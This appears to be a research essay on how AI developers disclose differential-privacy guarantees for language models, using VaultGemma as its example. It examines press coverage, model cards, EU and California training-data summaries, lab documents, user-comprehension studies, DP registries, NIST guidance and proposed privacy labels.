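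SiliconANGLE also wrote that Google imagined using VaultGemma to analyze patient data "without any risk of a privacy breach". The closest passage in Google's documents is in the model card, which suggests that developers could fine-tune the model on healthcare data. Google's claim there is about risks from the base model's pretraining data, not patient records. VaultGemma's ε does not cover those records, whether a hospital uses them for fine-tuning or types them in as prompts.

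Several journalists understated how much privacy protection reduced VaultGemma's performance. SiliconANGLE said, in substance, that there was no performance hit, and Techzine's headline described privacy "without compromising performance". Both cited results on the MMLU and Big-Bench tests, which do not appear in Google's documents. Google says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The Decoder reported that comparison, as did Help Net Security in a picture caption.

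Coverage could be both short and accurate. In *Google releases VaultGemma, its first privacy-preserving LLM* (2025), Ryan Whitwam of Ars Technica wrote that the model uses differential privacy to "reduce the possibility of memorization". This wording is no longer than an absolute claim, and it is true for any ε that offers real protection. Whitwam also described a "privacy budget" that developers trade against computing power and data, but he did not give its value or the privacy unit.

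DeepLearning.AI's article kept the exception for repeated text, warning that the protection applies only to unique examples and illustrating this with a celebrity's leaked address that several publications had printed. But the warning came near the end. The article opened by calling VaultGemma "guaranteed not to remember" private facts that may appear only once, and a reader who stops after the first paragraph may miss how much the guarantee depends on the word "once". The article also described the model as statistically indistinguishable from one trained without a particular 1,024-token sequence, which correctly identifies the sequence as the unit of protection but overstates the protection at ε = 2.

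These seven articles show that most coverage can omit a qualifier even when the company's announcement states it in plain English. They are too few to show how the press usually covers DP, and all of them come from outlets for readers interested in technology. Nobody has measured what readers believed after reading them.

### What model cards and datasheets ask for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed model cards as records of one or two pages that help people decide whether a model suits their purpose. The cards were not designed to report privacy guarantees. The main concern was that a good average can hide poor results for particular groups, so the paper recommended that developers break results down by factors such as age, gender and skin type, by combinations of these, and by conditions such as lighting or the type of camera.

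Their first example is a card for software that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports results separately for older and younger men and women, and shows that the software was much more likely to be wrong when it labeled an older man as smiling than when it gave that label to someone in another group. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this. Their second example compares two versions of a classifier that scores how "toxic" a comment is. The first version performed badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version did better.

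The same reasoning applies to VaultGemma's memorization test. Google reports one result for all training text in the model card, although the privacy guarantee is far weaker for text that appears in ten sequences than for text that appears in one. A breakdown by number of copies would be closer to what model cards were meant to contain.

ε itself needs a different kind of context. It is a limit for every record, so it has no average to break down by group, but it has conditions that change its meaning. The smile detector's card has a comparable case. Its error rates depend on how confident the software must be before it labels a face as smiling, so the card gives that threshold (0.5) with them. An ε without its δ and unit is like an error rate without the threshold, but the format asks for such conditions only when developers report performance.

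The original format has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

None of them has a field for a privacy guarantee. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues mention "privacy approaches used in model training and serving" only as optional. They also mention DP, but as a way to protect people in a model's test data. A developer could put ε under training methods, training data or risk mitigation, and complete every section without stating the unit, δ or which stages of training ε covers.

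A few more fields in a model card would help, but they would not guarantee that it is accurate. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues write that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its creators, and they doubt that cards could soon be standardized enough to prevent misleading results. They recommend combining cards with other checks, such as outside audits. Cards were meant to serve the people affected by models as well as developers, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) notes a concern that they are aimed more at practitioners and regulators.

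Datasheets, a related format, describe datasets instead of models. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. Their list contains dozens of questions, many of them about privacy:

- Can the data identify individuals, directly or in combination with other data?
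- Does the dataset contain confidential or sensitive information?
- Did people know about the collection, and did they consent?
- Can they withdraw their consent?
- Has anyone analyzed the possible effects on the people in the data?

Some of the other questions would help readers interpret an ε. One is what each instance in the dataset represents. Another is about errors, noise and redundancies, and answering it could lead a developer to disclose repeated text. But an instance in a dataset is not necessarily a privacy unit. The instances in Google's sources were documents, which became 1,024-token sequences only when Google prepared them for training.

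A datasheet also does not cover how a developer trained a particular model. The same datasheet could accompany both VaultGemma, which Google trained with DP, and Gemma 2, which it trained on the same data without DP. The guarantee applies to the training run, so the model card is the better place to report it.

Gebru and colleagues' experience with arranging and wording questions could help with either format. When they tested their questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in a separate section, so the researchers moved these questions to the relevant stages of a dataset's creation. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced questions about legal compliance with questions about facts. For DP, a factual question would be "How much text counts as one protected record?" rather than "Is the model private?", which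 requires the developer to make a judgment and invites a one-word answer.

Documentation formats can be extended. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) proposes adding a few security questions to the datasheet instead of creating a new document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organizations register a training dataset only if it has a datasheet. Additions to these formats would therefore reach developers who already use them, although some researchers would prefer a separate label for DP.

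### Training-data disclosures in the EU and California

Developers can omit the unit and scope from voluntary documents, so a legally required form might be a better way to get them published. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template that the European Commission published on July 24, 2025.

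The duty, which also covers open-weight models, has applied since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office can enforce the duty from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

VaultGemma came out in September 2025, after the duty began, and is probably large enough to count as a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training for models that generate text. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3 × 10²³ for VaultGemma.

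The template has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the type and approximate amount of data. The second lists the sources, including large public datasets, the most important websites scraped, and data from users of the provider's products. The third covers data processing, mainly copyright and the removal of illegal content. It does not cover DP or any other limit on memorization.

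Data protection is one of the template's stated aims, though. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary may help people exercise their data protection rights by showing what a provider scraped or collected from users. The summary does not replace the information that providers owe people under data protection law. The FAQ refers readers to providers' privacy statements for details about personal data.

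The provider must list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content in the summary, so someone who suspects that a model has learned their address could check whether the provider scraped a certain website, if the site is large enough to be listed. The summary would not help them judge how likely the model is to repeat the address. For that, they would need to know the privacy unit and roughly how often the address occurs in the data.

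The template deliberately leaves out much of this information. The European Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, and it wants to protect trade secrets about how providers select data and train models. It asks for the total amount of data only within one of three very broad ranges, so a provider doesn't have to disclose that it drew some documents up to seven times, a detail Google included in its technical report. The law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" rather than technically detailed, so a mandatory field for δ is unlikely.

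The template does make clear which stages of training a summary covers. It must cover all of them, from pretraining to fine-tuning. If a company modifies someone else's model so heavily that it becomes the provider of a new one, it describes only the data it added and names the original model. A reader who compared such a summary with an announcement of "DP fine-tuning at ε = 0.1" could see that the model had earlier training data from elsewhere, but could not tell from the summary which of the two datasets the ε covered.

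Providers may add voluntary information to each part of the template, so Google could include VaultGemma's ε, δ and privacy unit. Nothing in the template would prompt Google to do so, or stop a provider from adding ε alone.

California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to post a summary of their training datasets online, and covers systems released or substantially changed since January 1, 2022. Developers must disclose whether the datasets include personal information, as California's consumer privacy law defines it, and whether they include aggregated consumer information. They must also disclose the approximate number of data points and any cleaning, processing or other modification of the datasets and its purpose.

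The question about modification is the closest to a request for a privacy measure. A developer that deleted phone numbers before training would have to mention it, but one that used DP-SGD could reasonably leave it out, because DP-SGD changes the training rather than the datasets. Readers also couldn't infer the privacy unit from the number of data points, because a developer could count documents for the legal summary but use sequences as the unit for its ε.

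The question about personal information has a similar weakness. Almost any large collection of web text contains some, so the answer would be "yes" for both VaultGemma and Gemma 2. The two summaries would describe the same data in much the same way, and a Californian who compared them could not tell that Google had limited what VaultGemma could learn from it.

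## Where lessons from data-sharing studies fail for frontier models

In most studies of how people understand differential privacy (DP), researchers ask participants to imagine sharing their own data. Frontier models, the most capable systems from the leading labs, learn largely from text written by people who were never asked to share it. People who read about these models are often buyers, developers, journalists or regulators, and they may find no ε to interpret.

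### What labs disclose about DP

Anthropic publishes a long safety document called a system card with each major model. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, has a short section on training data. It lists public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, along with cleaning methods that include deduplication and classification. The section does not mention DP. Anthropic has since released version 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in this section.

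EU law requires a separate summary of training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for another model, Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. The sources include web crawls, licensed datasets, physical texts and some users' chats. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions if a user sends feedback about them or otherwise allows it. The summary does not mention DP for any of these sources. A lab could report a DP guarantee in the EU form's optional field for other information about data processing, but Anthropic entered "Not applicable" there.

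These documents give readers no guarantee to rely on, for either web text or chats. Anthropic could still be using DP, but a lab that had accepted the resulting loss of performance would have good reason to mention it.

Practice at other labs is harder to establish. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) criticized OpenAI and Google for publishing only very brief descriptions of the training data for GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Both companies have released newer models since, and a brief description might omit DP even if the lab had used it, so the criticism doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google or the developers of open-weight models train their current flagship models with DP.

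Readers may struggle to find the right document. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* describes a search for the summaries that EU law requires. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's more or less by accident, on dedicated pages, and OpenAI's on a general help page about the AI Act.

### People nobody asked

The most successful explanation of ε so far, from the workplace experiment by Nanayakkara and colleagues, compares the odds of a bad outcome if a person takes part with the odds if they don't. A lab could calculate similar odds for a model trained on web text, since DP compares training with and without a given record. But the odds helped participants in the experiment decide whether to take part. Someone whose blog post is in the training data can no longer make that decision by the time a lab publishes ε,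 and may never learn that the post is there.

People can often read text its author never meant for everyone, as Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* against the usual reply that the text was public anyway. The web contains leaked emails, copied private conversations, posts made public by mistake, and personal details published to hurt the person concerned. Authors also delete or correct pages, but a model trained on an earlier copy may preserve the old version.

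Users who let a lab train on their chats are closer to the participants in the studies, because they have a real choice. The odds format would suit them, but only if the lab trained with DP and treated each user, rather than each sequence, as one record. Even then, the odds would leave out people who never agreed to the training, such as a friend whose message about an illness the user pastes in. Brown and colleagues conclude that users mostly cannot give informed consent to such training. Among their reasons are that other people hold the same information and that even specialists don't fully understand the risks.

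Policymakers may find it more useful to ask whether the lab should have collected the text at all. Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, write that DP suits organizations that must collect and publish data. The US Census Bureau, for example, must by law publish statistics and keep answers confidential. They advise policymakers to be wary when DP is used to justify invasive data gathering by organizations with no such duty. This warning applies to AI companies because they choose to train on web text.

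Seeman and Susser (2024), in *Between Privacy and Utility*, worry that DP can shield data collectors from criticism by drawing attention to what they release and away from how they got the data. They imagine a hospital whose patients join a study of a rare genetic disease after hearing that DP will keep their disease status private. An insurer combines the published results with data on consumer spending, picks out people who probably have the disease and raises their premiums. The patients say the hospital broke its promise. The company that ran the DP system replies that it worked as intended, since the insurer could have drawn similar conclusions without the published results.

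The company may be right about the mathematics, but the patients had agreed to something broader than differential privacy (DP) could deliver. A lab could likewise defend a web-trained model against a complaint about scraping by citing a small ε. Seeman and Susser still see value in DP and want organizations to state such assumptions openly.

### A single report and unlimited questions

Participants in the workplace experiment only had to picture one report going to one manager, whereas anyone can ask a language model any question, as often as they like.

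Asking the model more questions does not raise ε, because the guarantee covers the model's weights and therefore any use of them. But an attacker who keeps asking has more chances to succeed. Suppose a text that fits in one sequence contains a random ten-digit number, and the attacker can check whether a guess is correct. The table shows the highest chance, at VaultGemma's ε = 2, that at least one of the model's answers contains the number, assuming each answer contains a different guess.

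| Answers the attacker collects | Model trained without the text | Model trained with the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,350 |

All three rows describe the same model and ε. To state the odds, a lab would have to choose a secret, a number of attempts and the attacker's starting knowledge. The researchers who ran the experiments also chose their scenario, but they had no product to sell. A lab could make the protection look excellent by choosing a long random number as the secret and leaving out yes-or-no facts, for which ε = 2 allows an attacker to go from 50% to 88% certainty.

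The choice of scenario matters because DP limits relative risk, meaning how much more likely a disclosure becomes. Nanayakkara and Hullman point out that many people find it more natural to base decisions on absolute risk. At ε = 8, an attacker who initially gives a suspicion a one-in-a-billion chance of being true can raise that to at most about 3 in a million, which hardly anyone would worry about, while one who starts at 1 in 1,000 can reach as much as 75%.

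To estimate the absolute risk, policymakers need to know what attackers could learn elsewhere, such as from data brokers, which buy and sell personal information. A census office can at least attempt this for a fixed list of questions, but a lab would have to do it for every kind of fact in trillions of words of training data.

Nanayakkara and Hullman also ask whether worst-case reasoning fits the situation. It fits a whistleblower or a protected witness, for whom even a small chance of exposure may be too much. People in other situations may reasonably decide based on what is most likely to happen. A frontier model's training data can include text about both kinds of people, so neither way of reasoning suits everyone the model affects.

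The harm also depends on who receives the information. In another example from Brown and colleagues, Bob texts a crisis hotline about his mental health. The counselor may tell emergency services if Bob is in danger, but otherwise has to keep the conversation private. Sharing the same information can therefore be appropriate or a serious violation, depending on who receives it. ε limits how much the text can affect the model, regardless of who is asking. The odds format tells readers how likely a disclosure is. In the workplace scenario, readers could also judge how bad a disclosure would be because they could picture the manager receiving the information, but people reading about a model's ε have no specific recipient to picture.

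### Facts that other people wrote down

In the workplace survey, each employee's answer was in exactly one record, so "if you do not take part" had a clear meaning. Brown and colleagues show that the phrase has no such clear meaning for ordinary conversation. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce.

| What the developer removes before training | What remains about Alice's divorce |
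|---|---|
| Alice's message about it | Bob's question about custody and his message to Charlie |
| Everything Alice wrote | The same two messages |
| The whole conversation between Alice and Bob | Bob's message to Charlie |

Treating each user as one record protects everything Alice wrote, which Brown and colleagues consider much more appropriate than protecting single sentences. But it doesn't hide the divorce, because Bob wrote about it too.

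Some people are exposed by text they did not write. In the Enron emails, Brown and colleagues found an employee who sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. The wife did not work at Enron, so a phrase such as "your risk if you take part" would make no sense to her.

DP protects information less when more people share it. Widely known facts are usually less private, but Brown and colleagues reject this as a general rule. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about secret offshore companies, for over a year before publishing. At ε = 2 per user, the group-privacy rule gives ε = 600 for a secret that 300 people wrote about, which is no protection. Removing duplicates would not solve this, because the journalists described the same secret in different words.

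A guarantee for each secret would match what people want, but the developer would first have to find every passage that reveals a secret. DP is useful largely because it avoids that task. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that labs should train general models only on text its authors explicitly meant for the public. Users could then adapt a model to their private data on their own devices, as long as nobody else used the adapted version.

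The examples Brown and colleagues give are a strong reason not to call a model "privacy-preserving" just because its developer used DP. They are a weaker reason to avoid DP, since Brown and colleagues accept that a model protects an individual user better when trained with it than without it. They also acknowledge that their own proposal runs into a similar difficulty, because a developer would have to work out which texts on the web were really meant for everyone.

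### Readers who want to use the model

Most studies measured whether people would share their data. A hospital choosing a model instead wants to know whether the model might reveal a stranger's details to a patient, and whether fine-tuning would expose the hospital's own records. A regulator may want to know what data the lab collected. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that privacy watchdogs can't assess whether AI might be trained on sensitive data.

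*Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) studied data analysts, who are closer to these readers. The researchers gave 15 people with data science experience two versions of the same statistics on how often people in each country viewed each Wikipedia page. The Wikimedia Foundation had rounded the counts up to the next hundred in one version and added DP noise to them in the other. The researchers wrote documentation for both versions and watched participants use it. Few participants knew much about DP beforehand.

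Fourteen of the 15 participants could find the page with the most views and state the margin of error for that count, which was in the documentation. In the DP version, the margin was about 36 views either way. The next task was to average ten days of views and give the margin for the average. In the DP version, the errors are independent and partly cancel out, so the margin shrinks by a factor of √10, to about 11. With the rounded data, the margin stays the same. Only three participants answered correctly. Many of the others thought the uncertainty would grow, and one compared it to interest building up in a savings account.

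The study tested margins of error, not ε, and was too small to show how common such mistakes are. But how privacy budgets combine is no more intuitive. An experienced buyer who finds two models' budgets in their documentation may still not know whether to add them.

Several participants also thought the DP version might be less private because it was more useful. One felt that rounding was safer because it gave people less idea of the true value. A buyer could make the same mistake with a model by taking VaultGemma's weak test results as a sign of strong privacy, or a better model's results as a sign that its guarantee offers little protection. Accuracy is a poor guide to privacy because a developer can improve it at the same ε with more data and computing power.

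### The missing baseline

Experiments on DP often include a group that reads about the same situation without any privacy protection. Readers of AI announcements rarely see that comparison. If one lab publishes ε = 8 for all its training data and another publishes nothing, only the first has given experts a number to criticize. A model trained without DP has no finite ε to publish. The table compares the formal limits for a text that fits in one sequence, leaving out δ.

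| What could happen | DP training at ε = 8 | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker who is 50% sure the text was in the data becomes more certain | Up to 99.97% | Up to 100% |
| An attacker with a one-in-a-million suspicion becomes more certain | Up to 0.3% | Up to 100% |
| The model gives a random ten-digit number from the text in one attempt | At most 1 in 3.4 million | No limit |

The top row makes ε = 8 look almost worthless, but the other two rows show a real difference. A lab that explained its guarantee only with the coin-flip case would hide its advantage over a competitor that offered no guarantee.

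Nobody seems to have tested whether readers prefer a lab that publishes no ε to one that does. Research on unfamiliar numbers suggests that most non-experts would ignore a figure like ε = 8 published on its own. Specialists are more likely to react, because they know the rule of thumb that ε should be below 1, and journalists may quote them. This happened to Apple after researchers worked out its daily privacy budgets. A company that collected the same data without adding noise would have had no budget for researchers to calculate.

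The 2020 US census shows how openness can attract criticism, although the main complaint was about accuracy. The Census Bureau had previously protected people by swapping data between households. When it announced a switch to DP, it faced hostile news coverage and lawsuits. Yet Triedman and colleagues cite research finding that the DP noise affected accuracy less than swapping had. Nanayakkara and Hullman warn that data users may lose trust when an organization starts to add noise openly, especially if it had kept its earlier methods secret.

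Labs have little to gain from publishing a large ε, even an honest one. A lab can publish nothing, publish a small ε that covers only fine-tuning, or train the whole model with DP and publish a larger ε. The last option offers the most protection, but it reduces performance the most and may look the worst. Buyers can see the lost performance in any benchmark table but can't easily see the added privacy.

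An obvious reply is that readers should assume a lab that says nothing about privacy offers no guarantee. This extends a rule proposed by Cyffers, who wants anyone claiming to protect privacy without DP to bear the burden of proof. She argues that people now sometimes accept such methods until a researcher breaks them, although each flawed method may need its own attack and researchers have little incentive to do that work. Her rule doesn't cover a lab that says nothing, because that lab has made no claim to justify.

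A model without a privacy guarantee may still leak little. Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without DP, repeated very little of its training text in Google's test. A model from a lab that reports no ε could even repeat less than another lab's model with ε = 8, but the first lab can't promise that a better attack won't extract more.

A lab could also exploit the rule by publishing ε = 1,000 and presenting it as better than publishing nothing. At that value, even an attacker who starts with a one-in-a-million suspicion could become certain, so readers should treat such a number, like no number at all, as providing no formal guarantee. Cyffers suggests that developers who get a large ε first check whether their accounting is too loose, then look for a better algorithm. If neither helps, they can still use DP, but without claiming full privacy.

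Readers should also apply the rule to each stage of training, so that a lab loses most of the advantage of publishing a small ε for fine-tuning alone. But the rule changes a lab's incentives only if buyers and journalists use it, for example by writing that a company has published no privacy guarantee for its training data.

### What carries over

Plain statements of consequences should work for frontier models too. In the health-app experiments, they worked far better than definitions, but only for the consequence they described. So a sentence about what a model may repeat from its training data probably won't help readers understand what happens to their chats.

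The two numbers in the odds format are also still useful if they compare a model trained with a certain text to one trained without it, instead of comparing taking part to staying out. Both numbers need the same denominator. In the example with a million attempts, "about 7 in 10,000 compared with 1 in 10,000" is much easier to judge than "1 in 1,350 compared with 1 in 10,000". Cyffers points out that even doctors make basic mistakes with probabilities, so a shared denominator matters for professional readers too.

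Readers with low numeracy need more help with a model's privacy disclosure than they did in the experiments. Arrays of 100 icons worked well for the workplace survey, but they can't show a risk as small as 7 in 10,000. A sentence such as "about seven times as likely, but still very unlikely" might work better, though nobody seems to have tested one on readers of an AI announcement. The Wikipedia study suggests that people with more training would also benefit if the developer did the arithmetic, since nearly all participants could use a margin they were given but few could calculate a new one.

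## What a disclosure should publish alongside epsilon

Nearly all participants in the Wikipedia study could use a figure they were given, but few could calculate a new one. A useful disclosure therefore has to contain more than ε and leave less arithmetic to the reader. Researchers have proposed several lists of what to add, mostly for specialists, but nobody seems to have tested one on readers of an AI announcement.

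### The Epsilon Registry

Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019), in *Differential Privacy in Practice*, interviewed 11 people from seven organizations, all the users of DP they knew of in 2016. The organizations had no common way of choosing ε. One was considering values of about 1, 2 and 4 for a year. Another had a total budget of 0.1, which the interviewee called "an arbitrary choice". A third had started from the value in an earlier system.

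Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry, where organizations could learn from one another and outsiders could compare organizations. For each dataset, an organization would submit seven items, only one of which is ε. The table applies these items to VaultGemma.

| Registry item | What it means | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Paths of privacy loss | Uses through which one person's data could reach somebody else | Anyone can download the model and question it |
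| Granularity | What counts as one protected record | A sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| ε per record | The budget for each path | At most 2.0 |
| Burn rate | How fast privacy loss builds up for one person | Unknown, because Google does not know whose text is in which sequence |
| Retirement | The total loss at which the organization stops using the data | No finite total, because Gemma 2 used the same data without DP |
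| Variant | Which definition of DP applies | The one with ε and δ |
| Justification | Why the organization made these choices | In part: Google explains the sequence length by computing cost |

Publishing burn rate and retirement would have revealed the main weakness of Apple's early system, which had a daily privacy budget but no lifetime limit. These two items are less suited to a language model because they depend on the organization being able to track one person's data over time.

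Dwork and colleagues also explain why a large ε needs more context than a small one. They imagine that someone wants to know how many people in a database floss regularly. An organization could add a little noise to each person's answer and publish all the answers with names, or add a little noise to the total and publish only that. Both methods can have the same very large ε, but the first reveals nearly everyone's habits and the second reveals hardly anyone's. At a small ε, either method would hide each person's answer well.

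Dwork and colleagues expected few companies to publish such details voluntarily. Companies may fear helping attackers, think buyers can't interpret the details, or worry about legal liability if a public statement is wrong. They therefore called for a disclosure law. They accepted that the general public might not understand the entries, but hoped experts would use them to expose privacy theatre.

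A law limited to users of DP would impose extra paperwork and criticism only on labs that had accepted weaker performance for the sake of privacy, because labs that trained without DP would have nothing to register. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring every developer to say whether any formal privacy guarantee covers the training data. For most models, the answer would be "No formal privacy guarantee covers this model's training data."

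### The registries that followed

For several years, the nearest thing to a registry was Damien Desfontaines's blog post *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. Its main list includes only projects whose privacy parameters and privacy unit are public, and projects that merely mention DP go at the end. Other publications could copy this rule.

OpenDP, a Harvard-based project that develops free DP software, announced a fuller registry with several partners in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). It builds on a version that the Irish company Oblivious started. According to Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database*, the registry includes systems from Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's statistics office.

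Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, set out the fields and a plan for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, to host it. They based the fields on Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan's *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). The fields fall into three tiers:

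- Tier 1 covers the basics, such as who published the product, when and for what use.
- Tier 2 adds the variant of DP, the privacy unit, the parameters and whether the system is local or central.
- Tier 3 adds details such as the exact adjacency rule, the accounting, the tuning of settings and the reasons for each choice.

Several Tier 3 fields would reveal omissions common in AI training. One covers quantities that the organization computed from the same data and published without DP, which for VaultGemma would include the tokenizer and, on a broad reading, all of Gemma 2. Another covers privacy loss from preprocessing and choosing settings. But the draft has no separate field for leakage tests or repeated records, two of the most important things to know about a language model.

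The tiers measure how much an organization has disclosed, not how well it protects anyone. A system with ε = 1,000 could reach Tier 3 if its developer described it fully. Altman and colleagues explain this, as does OpenDP, but OpenDP's *Transparency Tiers* marks Tier 1 with one asterisk and Tier 2 with two, which look like a hotel's star rating. Practitioners who use the registry at work will probably learn the difference, but a journalist who visits it once could easily report that a model had earned a high privacy score.

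The plan for NIST to host the registry is still uncertain. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), slides from February, gave a launch date of about August 2026, but there seems to have been no public report of a launch. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary restricted the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to confidentiality methods from the early 1970s. The order covers the two agencies' publications and not the registry, but NIST is also part of the Commerce Department.

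### NIST's order of checks

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) arranges the things to check in a pyramid. In the draft, announced in December 2023, ε is the smallest block, at the top, and the exposure of data during collection is the largest, at the bottom. Each part depends on the parts below it. The final version keeps the pyramid and describes several "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in turning the mathematics into a working system.

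Readers of VaultGemma's model card first see ε, the top of the pyramid. A reader who started at the bottom would first ask what text Google collected and who can still read the original, and would consider ε only after checking everything it depends on.

The pyramid gives a good order for a disclosure, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guide, said in NIST's announcement of the final version that there is "no simple answer" for how to balance privacy with usefulness. The guide is for people who evaluate DP software at work, who have more time and training than most readers of a product page. In comments on the draft, the World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, objected that terms such as "privacy loss budget" could lose their meaning for policymakers.

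### What twelve experts would put on a label

The most detailed proposal, in *We Need a Standard*, is a label modeled on food labels. Onyinye Dibia and four colleagues interviewed 12 specialists from ten organizations for the paper in 2024. All had at least five years' experience with differential privacy, and several had helped build systems for the US government or large companies. The researchers asked what a label should contain and whether each item mattered to the general public and to technical readers.

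Their answers fell into nine categories. The table lists ε and δ separately, although they belong to the same category. A "yes" in the table means "very important" or "somewhat important".

| Information | Matters to the public (yes–no) | Matters to technical readers (yes–no) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy parameters: ε | 8–2 | 9–1 |
| Privacy parameters: δ | 1–2 | 3–0 |
| Privacy unit | 6–2 | 7–0 |
| Usefulness of the results, such as error rates | 2–3 | 5–0 |
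| Mechanism, such as the type of noise | 0–4 | 4–0 |
| Settings, such as the noise multiplier and batch size | 0–4 | 4–0 |
| Deployment model (local or central) | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Results of leakage tests | 2–0 | 2–0 |
| Interpretation, such as an attacker's error rates | 0–1 | 1–0 |
| Other, such as group privacy and checks of the software | – | – |

The counts do not add up to 12 because the interviewers asked each expert only about the items he or she had named. A score of 3–0 means that three experts raised the subject and agreed. The other nine may have had no view or a different one.

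ε has the most support for the public, but the totals hide a difference in strength. All six experts who wanted the public to see the privacy unit called it very important. Of the eight who wanted the public to see ε, only four did. One expert called the unit "the one technical thing" they would like the general public to understand. Seven said that people often overlook it.

Even specialists can misread a guarantee when its privacy unit is unclear. The paper describes a published dataset of people's movements whose statement about the unit was so confusing that other differential privacy researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than claimed. The original team had to publish a clarification.

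Several experts warned against relying on numbers. One said that numbers are easy to compare, and that people would compare them and "get maybe wrong conclusions". Another complained that discussions of DP had become "just about epsilon". The experts' wide disagreement about good values of ε supports the warning. Five regarded an ε of at most 4 as common or ideal. One said anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for data with many attributes.

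The experts' suggestions for δ would be hard to apply to AI training. One expert proposed 1/√n, where n is the number of records. VaultGemma's training data has about 13 billion sequences, so δ could be about 9 × 10⁻⁶, around 80,000 times the value Google published. An algorithm that exposed each sequence with that probability would expose more than 100,000 of them on average. Another expert's formula, 1/(n log n), gives about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is stricter than Google's value. Because the suggestions differ so much, readers would learn very little from a label that called δ "standard".

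The researchers proposed a two-layer label, with short summaries for everyone on the top layer and technical details for readers who click through. Ten experts liked this design, and two wanted a middle layer for readers such as demographers. None of the experts had suggested the design independently; the interviewers described it and asked for reactions, so the support is weaker evidence than it sounds.

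The experts also did not agree on how to write the top layer. The researchers write that how to communicate with a general audience "remains a major open question". Their prototype, filled in with values from the Wikimedia Foundation's page-view data, is only an illustration, and they have not tested it on readers. Its use of a lock to mark ε looks risky, because some people in earlier studies mistook DP for encryption.

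A label that listed only the experts' most frequent suggestions would also omit some of what matters most for a language model. Fewer experts suggested including group privacy, which covers repeated text, or the use of data without DP. Most of the experts had worked on statistics about people, where each person usually has one record or a known number of them, whereas repetition in web text can remove the guarantee altogether.

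### Objections to a fuller disclosure

Some experts feared that a long label would overwhelm readers. One said the public doesn't need δ if specialists agree on a tiny value. Another considered the gradient cap redundant once ε is known, which is correct for DP-SGD because the accountant doesn't use the cap.

Splitting the disclosure into two layers partly answers this objection, but the top layer can still be too short. In the health-app experiments, most readers who learned that hackers could see the raw data did not infer that employees could see it too. A disclosure can omit parameters that readers would not use, but readers can't be expected to infer a risk that it leaves out. The top layer should therefore include fewer numbers to make room for the few situations that readers are most likely to get wrong.

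Four experts suggested replacing or supplementing ε with colors or with words such as "high", "medium" and "low". One compared this to the energy ratings on household appliances. Ratings are easy to read, but they depend on the same assumptions as ε and make those assumptions harder to see.

A privacy rating based on ε alone can mislead. One expert's scale counts ε below 1 as high privacy, 1 to 10 as medium and above 10 as practically none. On that scale, VaultGemma would rate "medium" for text that appears in one training sequence and "practically none" for text that appears in seven, where ε is 14. A chatbot with ordinary pretraining and DP fine-tuning at ε = 0.1 would rate "high", although the DP guarantee wouldn't limit what it can repeat from the web text used in pretraining.

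Some of the experts wanted ranges adapted to the type of model or data, which would help. Ratings could work among models whose guarantees use the same privacy unit and cover the same stages, once specialists agreed on the cutoffs. Until then, a plain list of what the guarantee covers is safer.

Privacy labels have a mixed record. An early design by Patrick Kelley and colleagues helped people find information that was buried in privacy policies. But later studies, which *We Need a Standard* cites, found that Apple's labels for iPhone apps can be hard to find and are sometimes misleading.

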